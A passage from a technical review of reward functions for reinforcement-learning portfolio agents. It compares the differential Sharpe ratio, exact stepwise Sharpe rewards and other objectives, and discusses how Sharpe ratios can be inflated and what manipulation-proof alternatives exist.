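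Starting values can dominate the first days of an episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026), first presented at a workshop in 2023, starts with A = B = 0 and η of about 1/252, so the formula gives zero divided by zero on the first day. On the second day, the variance depends on a single return. If the portfolio gains 1% on both days, the second reward is about 8. If it gains 0.1% and then 1%, the second reward is about −639, because the 1% gain is very large relative to the variance estimated from the first day. Once the averages have settled, a typical reward is about 1 in size, so one such day could outweigh a year of ordinary rewards unless the programmer limits it. Abbade and Costa set a minimum for the variance, which helps, and a designer could also start the averages from earlier market data. The averages also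 settle slowly, and after 252 days from a zero start, the moving Sharpe ratio is still about 20% too low.

The last source of bias is the agent's state. The reward depends on A and B, so an agent that cannot observe them may see two identical situations with very different rewards. With B = 2, a gain of 3% earns 0.5 if A is 1 and 11.5 if A is −1. Sood and colleagues' agent observes its current portfolio weights, 60 days of returns for each asset and three measures of market volatility, but not A or B. It cannot reconstruct them, because the last 60 days account for only about 21% of the averages and the state omits the portfolio weights the agent held on those days. The critic's estimates therefore average over past records that look the same in the state. Adding A and B to the state would enlarge it by only two numbers.

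### The case for the reward

Moody and his co-workers designed the differential Sharpe ratio for online learning, in which a program adjusts its policy after every return instead of waiting for the end of an episode. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, Moody and Saffell explain that they derived it because online learning requires knowing how the latest return affects the Sharpe ratio. The moving averages make it possible to calculate this effect without storing the full history, and they gradually give less weight to old market data. They also work for a fund that trades indefinitely and so has no natural date for calculating a final ratio.

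The ordinary Sharpe ratio of an episode can be computed from the number of days, the sum of the returns and the sum of their squares. A program can update these daily and give the exact change in the ratio as the reward, so the moving version's low memory use is less of an advantage than it seems. Its main advantages are that it adapts and has no end date.

Moody and Saffell also used the reward differently from most later researchers. Their method, recurrent reinforcement learning, treats yesterday's A and B as constants and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises today's D. The effect of the return on the reward is then

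(B − AR) / (B − A²)^(3/2),

and the program multiplies this by the effect of its own settings on the return. It takes account of the previous position, since changing position costs money, but it uses neither a critic nor a discounted sum of future rewards. The critic's blindness to A and B therefore causes no trouble, and nor does the slow drift from the dropped terms.

PPO adds up the rewards, so an action's effect on later rewards matters. With log returns, a small investor's actions affect later rewards only through fees, which keeps credit assignment simple. The differential Sharpe ratio adds a measure of risk but loses this simplicity, because every action changes A and B and so affects later rewards even when trading is free.

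### Results against older investment methods

Moody and Saffell tested their program on the S&P 500 share index and three-month Treasury bills. For each year from 1970 to 1994, they trained it on the previous 20 years of monthly data and then let it buy the index, sell it short or stay out, at a trading cost of 0.5%. Trading by majority vote of 30 trained copies gave an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. The program bet against shares during the oil shock of 1974 and the crash of 1987. The researchers attribute most of its long-run success to avoiding large losses and earning high interest on bills.

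They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the discounted future reward of each action. A vote among ten copies of the Q-learning program had a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 and traded much more often than the recurrent program. The two systems differed in more than their treatment of future rewards. For example, the recurrent program was linear, while the Q-learning program used a neural network with 30 hidden units. The experiment therefore supports the recurrent system as a whole but cannot show how much the reward contributed.

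More recently, Sood and colleagues compared PPO agents with mean-variance optimisation, the classical method of choosing weights from estimated average returns and covariances. They ran ten one-year tests from 2012 to 2021, dividing money among the S&P 500's sector indices and cash. For each test, they trained five agents on five years of data and used the following year for validation. For the classical method, they used the previous 60 days of data to find the weights with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio each day. The tests did not include trading costs.

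| Average over the ten tests | PPO with differential Sharpe ratio | Mean-variance optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Annual volatility | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.17 | 0.68 |

Both had almost the same worst drawdown in any test, about 33%. The agents also changed their portfolios less, so trading costs would probably have widened their lead.

Sood and colleagues wanted both methods to pursue the same goal, which made the test fairer than many in that respect. But the classical method had a severe handicap. For an asset with a daily standard deviation of 1%, the average of 60 daily returns has a standard error of 0.13%, more than twice a typical daily mean of 0.05%, so the method was choosing portfolios largely on noise. The agents, by contrast, had five years of training data and extra indicators of market volatility. Agents trained on log returns might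 also have beaten the classical method, but the study trained no agents on another reward, so its results do not show whether the differential Sharpe ratio helped.

### Results against other rewards

Filos trained nine versions of his agents on the S&P 500's constituent stocks, once with log returns as the reward and once with the differential Sharpe ratio. All nine had higher Sharpe ratios with the differential reward, and seven also earned more money. The best reached 2.77, against 1.36 for the same version with log returns. The index had a Sharpe ratio of 1.95, higher than that of any version trained on log returns.

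This is the strongest evidence in the reward's favour, but the formula in the thesis has a plus sign where the derivation gives a minus. That may be only a misprint. If the code had the same error, though, the agents would have earned a bonus for volatility whenever their average return was positive, and the results would not be evidence about the real differential Sharpe ratio.

Liu and Yang found the opposite. Their agents chose weights for 200 large US stocks each month, with both long and short positions. They retrained every year on ten years of data and tested on the following year, from 2000 to 2020. They used PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns a single action for each state instead of a range of actions with probabilities. The Sharpe ratios in the test years were:

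| Algorithm | Log return | Differential Sharpe ratio | Differential downside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| DDPG | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The differential Sharpe ratio produced the lowest Sharpe ratio and the lowest compound return under both algorithms. Liu and Yang conclude that log returns are best whatever the metric, but in their own DDPG results the downside reward did better than log returns on all three metrics.

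They suggest that log returns worked well because the agent's state also consisted of return factors, which linked the network's inputs directly to the reward. They add that the log-return agent's learning curve rose most steeply, while the other two flattened sooner and were more volatile. That would be a difference in how easily the agents learned, not in which policy is best under each reward. The small amount of data may have widened this difference, since ten years contain only 120 monthly returns, which leaves the moving averages little time to settle. The study averaged the weights of five networks in each case, so luck in a single training run is a less likely explanation.

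The third comparison, *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler portfolio. PPO agents divided money among shares, government bonds and a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, changing the weights every two business days. The researchers trained 20 agents for each reward in each of three periods and charged them up to 0.25% for trading.

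Their own reward measures regret, the shortfall from what a better-informed investor would have earned. During training, a program called the oracle looks at returns over the next 14 business days and picks the weights w* with the best Sharpe ratio, less a charge for trading. If w is the agent's choice and m lists the average returns of the three options over those days, the reward is

w·m − w*·m.

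Using future returns in this way is legitimate because the agent needs rewards only during training. Its observations contain no future prices, and the researchers set the reward to zero during testing. The training, validation and test data did not overlap.

Despite the oracle's use of the Sharpe ratio, this reward does not favour a high Sharpe ratio. The term w*·m does not depend on the agent's current choice, so subtracting it leaves the day's best action unchanged. That action is to put everything into the option with the highest expected return over the next 14 days, whatever its risk. Today's choice affects only later values of w*, through the oracle's trading charge. The test results fit this reading:

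| Test period | Reward | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Differential Sharpe | 5.3% | 0.869 | 10.4% |
| | Regret | 6.4% | 0.857 | 10.8% |
| 2020–2021 | Differential Sharpe | 9.3% | 0.876 | 17.8% |
| | Regret | 12.8% | 0.844 | 26.6% |
| 2022–2023 | Differential Sharpe | −2.4% | −0.179 | 21.5% |
| | Regret | −0.7% | −0.005 | 20.5% |

The regret agents earned more in every period than the agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio, but the latter had slightly higher Sharpe ratios and smaller drawdowns in the first two, as their reward would suggest. The differential Sharpe ratio agents also beat the fixed 60/40 mix on the Sharpe ratio in all three periods, but by only 0.066, 0.008 and 0.004. An annualised Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45. The error in the difference between two similar portfolios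 is smaller, but averaging 20 agents cannot remove it, because all 20 traded over the same market history.

The training results are more informative because they do not depend on how well the agents performed on new data. In the first training period, agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.603, while agents trained on a reward with a drawdown limit reached 0.849. The first group therefore missed a policy that was much better on the metric their reward approximates. Scoring the drawdown agents' policy with the differential Sharpe ratio would show whether the first group failed to maximize their reward or the reward ranked the two policies wrongly.

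## Paying out the exact Sharpe ratio step by step

A program can reward the agent each day with the exact change in the Sharpe ratio of all the returns so far, instead of approximating the change in a moving Sharpe ratio. Nägele and colleagues developed this idea into a general method for metrics that are not plain sums.

### From a final figure to daily payments

Let f be the metric calculated from the returns so far. The reward on day t is

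f(r₁, …, rₜ) − f(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

These rewards telescope, as daily log returns do, so their sum is the metric for the whole episode. For the Sharpe ratio, the program has to keep three numbers, which are the mean return m, the mean squared return q and the number of days t. Each new return r updates the first two:

m becomes m + (r − m)/t

q becomes q + (r² − q)/t.

With a risk-free rate of zero, the running ratio is m/(q − m²)^(1/2). The updates are the same as those for the differential Sharpe ratio, except that 1/t replaces the fixed adaptation rate η. Every day therefore has equal weight, and the reward is a difference between two exact ratios instead of a derivative. With returns of 1%, 3%, 1% and 3%, the payments are:

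| Day | Return | Mean | Mean square | Running ratio | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | set to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1% | 1.67 | 3.67 | 1.77 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 3% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.23 |

The payments sum to 2, which is the Sharpe ratio over the four days. On the first day the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined, so it is set to zero in the table. Any other number would give the same total, because it would be added to the day 1 payment and subtracted from the day 2 payment.

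Nägele and colleagues prove that for every policy, the expected sum of the payments equals the expected metric. They first show that the payments telescope along any single sequence of returns, so they sum to the metric. They then show that the extra numbers follow from their previous values and the latest return, so adding them to the state introduces no new randomness. Each sequence in the original problem corresponds to exactly one in the new problem, but several can share the same counterpart. For example, if the metric is the highest reward, rewards of 5 and 3 leave the same record as rewards of 5 and 2. Sequences that share a counterpart have the same total, and the counterpart's probability is the sum of theirs, so the expectations agree.

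The exact reward therefore has no shaping bias, and it ranks both poor and good policies correctly. The new problem is also an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard algorithms keep their guarantees. The theorem assumes that rewards are not discounted and that the agent can see the extra numbers.

### Why the agent needs the running record

In the earlier three-day example, whether 2% or 4% was the better return on day 3 depended on the first two days. The daily payments reflect this:

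| First two days | Mean, mean square, days | Payment for 2% | Payment for 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 4% | 2, 8, 2 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 1%, 2% | 1.5, 2.5, 2 | 0.54 | −1.13 |

An agent that sees only market prices cannot tell the two rows apart, so it will sometimes choose wrongly however long it trains. The number of days elapsed matters too, because a new return has a weight of one third on day 3 and one thousandth on day 1,000. In an episode of fixed length, the agent can also use the day count to work out how much time is left to change the ratio.

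Nägele and colleagues illustrate the point with a two-step game in which the metric is the lower of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The player then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a first reward of 1, the gamble gives an average metric of 0.7 and the safe choice gives 0. After a first reward of −1, the gamble can only lower the metric, so the safe choice is better. A player who remembers the first reward can average −0.15. A player who doesn't remember it does best by always gambling, which averages −0.2. An earlier method by Cui and Yu, which does not extend the state, always makes the safe choice and averages −0.5.

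Three numbers are enough to compute the Sharpe ratio, however long the episode lasts. Other metrics can need more, and in the worst case the state has to contain every past return. The median return, for example, has no exact summary of fixed size.

### Noise and discounting

A reward that the right policy maximises can still be hard to learn from. The running Sharpe ratio is very unstable at first. If daily returns are independent, its standard error is about 0.32 after 10 days and 0.06 after 252. The rewards that follow the action on day 11 add up to the final ratio minus the ratio after day 10. This difference has about 24 times the variance of the final ratio, so early in the episode daily rewards give a noisier signal than a single reward at the end.

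A critic that receives the three extra numbers as input can in principle remove this noise, since they determine the ratio after day 10, but it first has to learn the formula. The designer can make the critic's task easier, without changing the total reward, by setting the running ratio to zero for the first 20 or 60 days and giving the accumulated amount as reward on the following day.

Discounting causes a bigger problem, because it stops large early rewards from cancelling out. Suppose the first three returns are 1%, 1.01% and 0%. The first two are almost equal, so the running ratio jumps to 201 on day 2, then falls to 1.41 on day 3. The three rewards sum to 1.41 without discounting, but to 19.2 with a discount factor of 0.9. In a long episode, the discounted total from the first day is a weighted average of the running ratios on all days, with 90% of the weight on the first 22. An agent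 trained this way therefore no longer maximises the episode's Sharpe ratio.

### Better training results, equal test results

In the sector-index experiment described earlier, Nägele and colleagues repeated Sood and colleagues' experiment on data from 2006 to 2021. For each reward and each of ten overlapping periods, they trained five sets of five agents. From each set, they took the agent that did best in the evaluation year and tested it in the test year.

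| Average Sharpe ratio | Differential reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Evaluation years | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test years | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five sets. The differential reward performed worse on the training data by 2.82, a gap of about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

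Shaping bias may not explain the whole gap. The exact method also gives the agent three more numbers to observe, so part of its advantage could come from the extra information. A third group, trained on the differential reward with its moving averages A and B in the state, would separate the two effects. The training settings came from Sood and colleagues, who had tuned them for the differential reward, so tuning them for the exact reward might have widened the gap.

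The training ratios themselves are a sign of overfitting. If 13.33 is an annualised figure, the daily ratio is 0.84, and a portfolio with that ratio and normally distributed returns loses money on only about one day in five. At the test ratio of 0.51, if also annualised, it loses money on nearly half of all days. The agents had evidently learned the history they trained on. The day count may have made this easier, because if every training episode starts on the same date, the agent can work out the date from the count.

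Performance fell by 12.8 from training to test with the exact reward and by 10.0 with the differential one. Removing a bias in the reward is of little use to an investor while overfitting does several times more harm than the bias.

These results don't show that the two rewards are equally good on new data. If the exact reward had kept its 27% advantage, its test ratio would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.53. The standard error of the difference between the two test averages is about 0.12, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of that size. That standard error also accounts only for luck in training, because all the agents traded in the same ten test years.

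Nägele and colleagues expect the exact reward to do consistently better once overfitting is under control, for example by training in realistic market simulators. Their test with a simulated spacecraft gives this some support. Agents in one group were penalised for their highest speed during the landing, and those in the other for the square of their speed at every step. The first group consistently found a better compromise between a good landing and a low top speed. Random wind made every landing different, so memorising one run would not have helped. A market simulator would offer the same variety, but the agents would also learn its errors.

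### Changing the critic instead of the reward

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the daily return as the reward and adds nothing to the state. It changes the Bellman equation, which normally defines a state's value as today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state. The critic instead predicts several statistics of future returns, and a formula computes the metric from them.

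For the Sharpe ratio, the statistics can be the number of days left, the sum of their returns and the sum of their squared returns. Moving back one day adds 1 to the first, that day's return r to the second and r² to the third. With daily returns of 1, 3, 1 and 3, the calculation starts at (0, 0, 0) after the last day and works back through (1, 3, 9), (2, 4, 10) and (3, 7, 19) to (4, 8, 20). The last triple gives a mean of 2, a mean square of 5 and a Sharpe ratio of 2. To judge an action, PPO compares the ratio that includes the observed return with the ratio the critic predicted.

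On the first day this is the Sharpe ratio of the whole episode. On later days it covers only the days that remain, which can favour a different action. Suppose a portfolio has returned 2% and 4%, and the agent can choose between two plans for the last two days:

| Plan | Sharpe ratio of the last two days | Sharpe ratio of all four days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, then 1% | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 1%, then 3% | 2.00 | 2.24 |

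An agent that considers only the remaining days picks the first plan, although the second gives a much better result for the episode. With the rewards of Nägele and colleagues, the agent also takes the first two returns into account and picks the second plan. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state. No such policy exists in this example, because the plan that is best from day 1 is not best from day 3.

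The order of averaging also differs. Tang and colleagues note that with PPO's randomised policy, their method in effect averages the rewards first and then applies the metric, whereas the expected Sharpe ratio applies the metric first and then averages. In a market where every day's return is random with the same mean, the expected return is the same each day, so its standard deviation across days is zero and the calculation leaves out risk. The problem is less severe when training on recorded prices, because the prices are fixed and their movements from day to day still count as risk. Only the randomness of the agent's own choices is averaged away.

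Tang and colleagues tested the method on the same sector indices, with test years from 2012 to 2021 and five random seeds, meaning five training runs with different random starting points. Their average test Sharpe ratios were:

- 1.12 ± 0.92 for the changed Bellman equation;
- 0.48 ± 0.79 for the exact daily payments;
- 0.29 ± 1.22 for the differential Sharpe ratio.

The new method's result is more than twice as good as its nearest rival's, but the difference may be due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations over five independent runs, the lead of 0.64 has a standard error of 0.54. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.6 to 1.9, so the method could have no advantage or even be substantially worse. The lead over the differential reward, 0.83, is no more certain, with a standard error of 0.68. It would take about 15 runs of each method for a lead of 0.64 to equal two standard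 errors. The results by year are somewhat more encouraging, since the method was the best or close to the best in eight of the ten test years, though this is a weaker result than being the best in all eight.

A comparison with the earlier studies is more troubling. All three used what is nominally the same environment, the same ten test years and PPO:

| Study | Differential reward | Exact payments | Changed Bellman equation |
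|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and colleagues | 1.17 | – | – |
| Nägele and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.51 | – |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.12 |

The differential reward scored from 0.29 to 1.17, a range wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the newest study. Its highest score slightly exceeds that of the method meant to replace it. Some of this variation may arise because the first two studies chose the best of five agents before the test. Implementation details probably matter too. Whatever the cause, a result from one implementation is weak evidence about which objective is better.

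Tang and colleagues also report a discount factor of 0.9. If they used it for all three methods, it would have distorted the exact step-by-step rewards in the way described above. Their formulas for the mean and variance contain no discount factor, so the new method may not have been affected.

### Three different Sharpe ratios

The average of per-episode ratios can differ from a single ratio for all days pooled together, as noted earlier. The methods here aim at different versions, and at least three need to be kept apart:

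- **The expected per-episode ratio** is the average of the Sharpe ratios of individual episodes. The exact payments maximise this.
- **The ratio of expectations** is the expected mean return divided by the expected standard deviation. A critic that predicts statistics and then divides them comes closer to this, though the exact result depends on which statistics it averages.
- **The long-run ratio** is the pooled ratio for an endless run.

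With a fixed policy and a single recorded price history, all three are equal, so the distinction is easy to miss in training. They differ when more than one future is possible. The table compares the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 2% in half of the episodes and 0.5% in the other half, with two steadier policies that have the same mean daily return of 0.1%.

| Daily standard deviation | Expected per-episode ratio | Ratio of expectations | Long-run ratio |
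|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 0.5% | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| Always 1% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Always 1.3% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Each definition ranks the policies differently. The first policy ranks best by the per-episode ratio, second by the ratio of expectations and worst by the long-run ratio. The per-episode average favours it because the calm episodes have very high ratios. A fund that averages its published yearly ratios is using the per-episode definition, while one that calculates a single ratio from decades of daily returns is close to the long-run definition.

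Ma and colleagues optimise the long-run Sharpe ratio by maximising η²/ζ, where η is the long-run mean reward after subtracting the best risk-free reward, and ζ is the variance of single rewards around η. This works only if the best Sharpe ratio is positive and larger in size than any negative one. Since the mean of the squared reward equals η² + ζ, maximising η²/ζ is the same as maximising κ, the mean of the squared reward divided by ζ.

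To remove the fraction, the algorithm takes a trial value of κ and looks for the policy with the highest value of

mean squared reward − κζ.

If the trial value is below the best attainable one, the policy found has a higher quotient, which becomes the next trial value. This step is called Dinkelbach's transform. The variance is still a problem, because it depends on the policy's own mean. The algorithm therefore replaces that mean with a fixed guess y, which gives an ordinary decision process with the reward

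r² − κ(r − y)².

A wrong guess overstates a policy's risk by κ(η − y)². The algorithm tries enough guesses to cover every possible mean, which guarantees that it finds the best policy overall, not just a local optimum.

In a test with three states and three actions in each, the policy with the highest mean reward earned 6.17 per step, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.8. The algorithm found a policy that earned 4.67 per step but had a Sharpe ratio of 9.9. At this optimum κ is 99 and y is 4.67, so the transformed reward is 14 for an original reward of 5, −28 for 4, and −1,778 for 9. Large gains are heavily penalised because they would make very steady rewards more variable. A faster version of the algorithm found this policy by solving nine ordinary decision problems. With 100 states and 100 actions, it had to solve about 3,100 such problems on average.

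The transformed reward depends only on the current reward and two constants. With the right constants, its best policy also has the best long-run Sharpe ratio. This makes the reward an aligned proxy, but not an order-preserving one, because by the earlier proof no such reward can rank all episodes as the Sharpe ratio does. The right constants depend on the best policy, so the designer can't know them in advance.

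If the moving averages A and B in the differential Sharpe ratio stay fixed at the long-run values of the best policy, the differential reward equals the transformed reward up to a positive factor and a constant. With a small adaptation rate, it therefore encourages the agent to maximize the long-run Sharpe ratio, while the exact step-by-step rewards encourage it to maximize the per-episode ratio. An agent trained on one reward can score worse than an agent trained on the other simply because the researchers scored them by the ratio that the other agent was trained to maximize.

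The algorithm of Ma and colleagues is not yet a practical way to train a portfolio agent. It handles only finite sets of states and actions, and it needs known transition probabilities, but nobody knows the probabilities of future prices. Ma and colleagues leave a version that learns from data to later work. They also exclude policies with no risk, because the ratio would have a zero denominator. They do this by assigning those policies a large artificial variance, so an agent could never hold only cash.

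## Strategies that inflate the Sharpe ratio itself

A reward that matches the Sharpe ratio exactly trains an agent to raise the ratio by any means, including ones that don't benefit the investor. Fund managers have long had the same incentive. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a manager with no forecasting skill can maximize the ratio by reshaping the distribution of returns (static manipulation) or by changing the amount of risk partway through the period (dynamic manipulation).

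### Selling the large gains

Static manipulation works because unusually large gains lower the ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the next year. On US data from 1981 to 1999, a fund that bought those firms and sold the others short would have gained between 46% and 101% every year. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because the gains varied. If the fund had discarded any gain above 46%, its return would have been the same every year and its ratio would have been infinite.

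A real fund can exchange large future gains for a payment now by selling call options on a share index it owns. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, so the fund gives up gains above the strike. In the paper's main example, the index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, cash earns 5%, and the yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.631. Selling calls on 84.3% of the holding, at a strike 1% above today's price, raises the ratio to 0.731.

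The standard Black–Scholes formula for option prices reproduces this result. For every 100 in the index, the fund receives 6.8 for the calls. Its expected gain over cash falls from 11.1 to 4.1, but the standard deviation falls proportionally more, from 17.5 to 5.6. If the fund then borrows to hold 2.71 times as much of this combination, its expected gain returns to 11.1 with a standard deviation of 15.1, still below the index's 17.5. But if the index falls 30% in a year, the fund finishes 76 behind cash, compared with 35 for the index alone.

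Selling puts as well, which insures their buyers against a fall, raises the ratio to 0.743. No combination of options on the index can exceed 0.748. If the logarithm of the index is normally distributed, this maximum is

S* = (exp((μ − r)²T/σ²) − 1)^(1/2),

where μ is the index's expected return, r the return on cash, σ the volatility, and T the length in years of the interval over which each return is measured. The possible improvement depends heavily on T. In the table, the yearly and monthly figures come from the paper, and the daily ones apply its formulas to T = 1/252.

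| Expected return above cash | Volatility | Gain in ratio, yearly returns | Monthly returns | Daily returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 15% | 18.6% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 15% | 15% | 42.0% | 2.8% | 0.13% |

An agent with a daily reward would therefore gain almost nothing from this kind of manipulation as long as prices move smoothly, but it could still inflate its Sharpe ratio by taking on the risk of a sudden crash. Suppose a strategy earns about 1% a month above cash, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, but has a 2% chance each month of losing 50%. Its average return is slightly negative. Yet about 30% of five-year records contain no crash, and these have an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 7. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report on a hedge fund that boasted the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998, apparently in part because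 it had sold puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

### Changing risk after a good or bad start

A fund can manipulate its Sharpe ratio dynamically without using options. Suppose its returns above cash so far have mean m and mean square q. If m is positive, the paper's best rule, rearranged, is to set the risk for the rest of the period so that the mean square of those later returns divided by their mean is also q/m. If m is zero or negative, the rule is to take as much risk as possible.

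For daily returns the rule becomes simpler. Let S be the annualised Sharpe ratio that the fund can expect from its investments, and H the ratio it has achieved so far. If H is positive, the fund should multiply its risk by S/H. The table applies this rule after 40% of the year, with S = 0.6:

| Ratio so far | Best change in risk | Expected final ratio, steady risk | Expected final ratio, best risk |
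|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | as high as possible | −0.04 | up to 0.46 |
| 0.2 | × 3 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | × 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.35 |

The investments are equally attractive in every row, so the investor has no reason to want these changes, but the fund often does because a short record depends mostly on luck. After 40% of a year, the annualised ratio has a standard error of about 1.6. Averaged over all possible starts, a single adjustment raises the expected ratio for the year from 0.60 to about 0.88 if borrowing is unlimited, or to about 0.69 if the fund can only reduce its risk. Measuring returns daily therefore removes most of the static gain but leaves a considerable dynamic gain.

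*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) calculates the strategy that maximizes the Sharpe ratio when the manager can adjust the portfolio throughout the year. The ratio is computed from final wealth across possible outcomes rather than from daily returns within one episode, but the best strategy follows the same pattern. In the paper's example, a stock rises 10% in a quarter with probability 60% and otherwise falls 10%. The manager starts with 109% of the fund in the stock, then moves to 79% after a gain or 148% after a loss. After three losses, the manager has 314% of the fund in the stock. A fourth loss leaves the investor with 41% of the original money, compared with 66% for someone who held the stock throughout.

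The strategy also depends on when the measurement period ends. If the odds are the same each quarter, a manager who maximises the quarterly ratio takes more risk than necessary over longer periods. For realistic stock returns, Cvitanić and colleagues find that the best one-year ratio is 3.7% to 8.5% higher than this manager's. Over five years the difference can reach 68%. An agent trained on one-year episodes and then used for five years would have a similar problem.

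Evidence on whether human managers behave this way is mixed. A 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks found that mutual funds that performed poorly in the first half of the year tended to increase their risk in the second half. Busse later disputed the finding using daily data.

### Whether trained agents would learn it

An agent trained on the exact step-by-step rewards already observes the running record that the dynamic strategy needs. Because those rewards have no shaping bias, the best policy will manipulate its risk wherever this raises the expected Sharpe ratio and the available actions allow it. In Nägele and colleagues' portfolio experiment, agents could reduce risk by moving into cash or steadier sectors.

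No published experiment appears to have tested whether trained agents do this. A researcher could give a trained policy the same market data with different running records and see whether its holdings become riskier after a poor record. The test should use new market data, because an agent that has memorised its training prices has easier ways to raise the ratio.

### A measure that rewards neither strategy

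In 2007 the same four economists who had analysed these strategies proposed a manipulation-proof performance measure. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists its requirements. The measure must:

- give each record a single score;
- depend on percentage returns, not on the size of the fund;
- give an uninformed investor no way to raise the estimated score by departing from the benchmark, while allowing an informed investor to do so;
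- be consistent with the standard conditions for market equilibrium.

A measure meets these requirements if it increases with every return, is concave, treats each period separately and has the form of a power function. Concavity means that each extra unit of gain adds less to the score, so borrowing more or adding unrewarded risk does not automatically raise the score. Treating periods separately prevents dynamic manipulation, because past returns do not change how much today's return adds to the score.

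Let xₜ be the growth of the portfolio in period t divided by the growth of cash, (1 + rₜ)/(1 + cₜ), where rₜ is the portfolio's return and cₜ the return on cash. The measure is

Θ = ln[(x₁^(1−ρ) + … + xₙ^(1−ρ))/n] / ((1 − ρ)Δt).

Here n is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The parameter ρ, which analysts usually set between 2 and 4, determines how strongly the measure penalises risk. The score Θ is the annual, continuously compounded return above cash that a riskless investment would need to match the portfolio's score.

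For example, suppose cash earns nothing and a fund returns 5%, 5%, 5% and 25% over four years. Its Sharpe ratio is 1.15. If the fund gives away most of the last gain and returns 6% that year, its Sharpe ratio rises to 12.1. With ρ = 3, Θ falls from 8.7% to 5.1%, as an investor would expect.

### Turning the measure into a dense reward

The sum inside the logarithm has one term for each period, which suggests the daily reward

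uₜ = (xₜ^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ).

If U is the average of these rewards over the episode, then

Θ = ln(1 + (1 − ρ)U)/((1 − ρ)Δt).

This always rises with U, so for episodes of equal length, the undiscounted sum of the daily rewards ranks return histories in the same order as Θ. A larger gain always earns a larger reward, and the agent does not need to observe its past returns to calculate the reward. As ρ approaches 1, uₜ approaches the log return above cash, so this reward extends log returns to more risk-averse investors.

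The match is no longer exact when the metric is the average of Θ over many episodes. Training maximises the average of U, but the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. When ρ is above 1, averaging Θ favours policies whose scores vary more between episodes. The difference is roughly

(ρ − 1)Δt × (variance of Θ between episodes)/2.

With ρ = 3 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between episodes, this amounts to 0.33 percentage points a year for monthly returns but only 0.02 for daily returns. Suppose policy A scores 5% in every episode, while policy B's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and average about 5.1%. Applying the formula to B's average monthly reward gives 4.8%, so the dense reward ranks A first, but the average of Θ ranks B first. A designer can avoid the conflict by averaging U over all episodes before calculating Θ, so that the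 dense reward ranks policies exactly as the metric does.

*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that the measure also penalises the risk of rare, large losses. But it can't penalise a crash that is missing from the data. The strategy in the earlier example, which usually earns 1% a month, would score highly on any record without a crash, so an agent trained on that record could still learn to sell crash insurance.

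### Reasons to keep the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is familiar to investors, and almost every portfolio experiment reports it, so new results are easy to compare with old ones. It also doesn't require researchers to choose a value of ρ, a choice that can change how the same strategies rank.

Manipulation also matters less when an agent can hold only shares and cash, because it can't sell options directly. The static gain is tiny for daily returns anyway. Kane and Marks studied a related problem in *Performance Evaluation of Market Timers*, where the ratio ranks managers wrongly when they can predict market movements. They found that measuring returns more often greatly reduces these errors.

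This defence is weaker against dynamic manipulation. In the earlier calculation, a fund that could only reduce its risk still raised its expected one-year Sharpe ratio by about 15%. If the fund again makes its adjustment after 40% of the period, the gain over five years shrinks to about 5%, because a longer record depends less on luck.

Researchers who keep the Sharpe ratio can also check a suspicious record with the doubt ratio, which Rácz describes. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be before the fund looked no better than cash. It equals 2 + Θ₂/(Θ₂ − Θ₃), where the subscripts are the values of ρ. An extremely high value means the record looks almost riskless for its return. A 2010 study by Brown and colleagues found doubt ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 80% of those 34. An agent that has memorised its training data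 could produce one too, so a high value alone doesn't prove manipulation.

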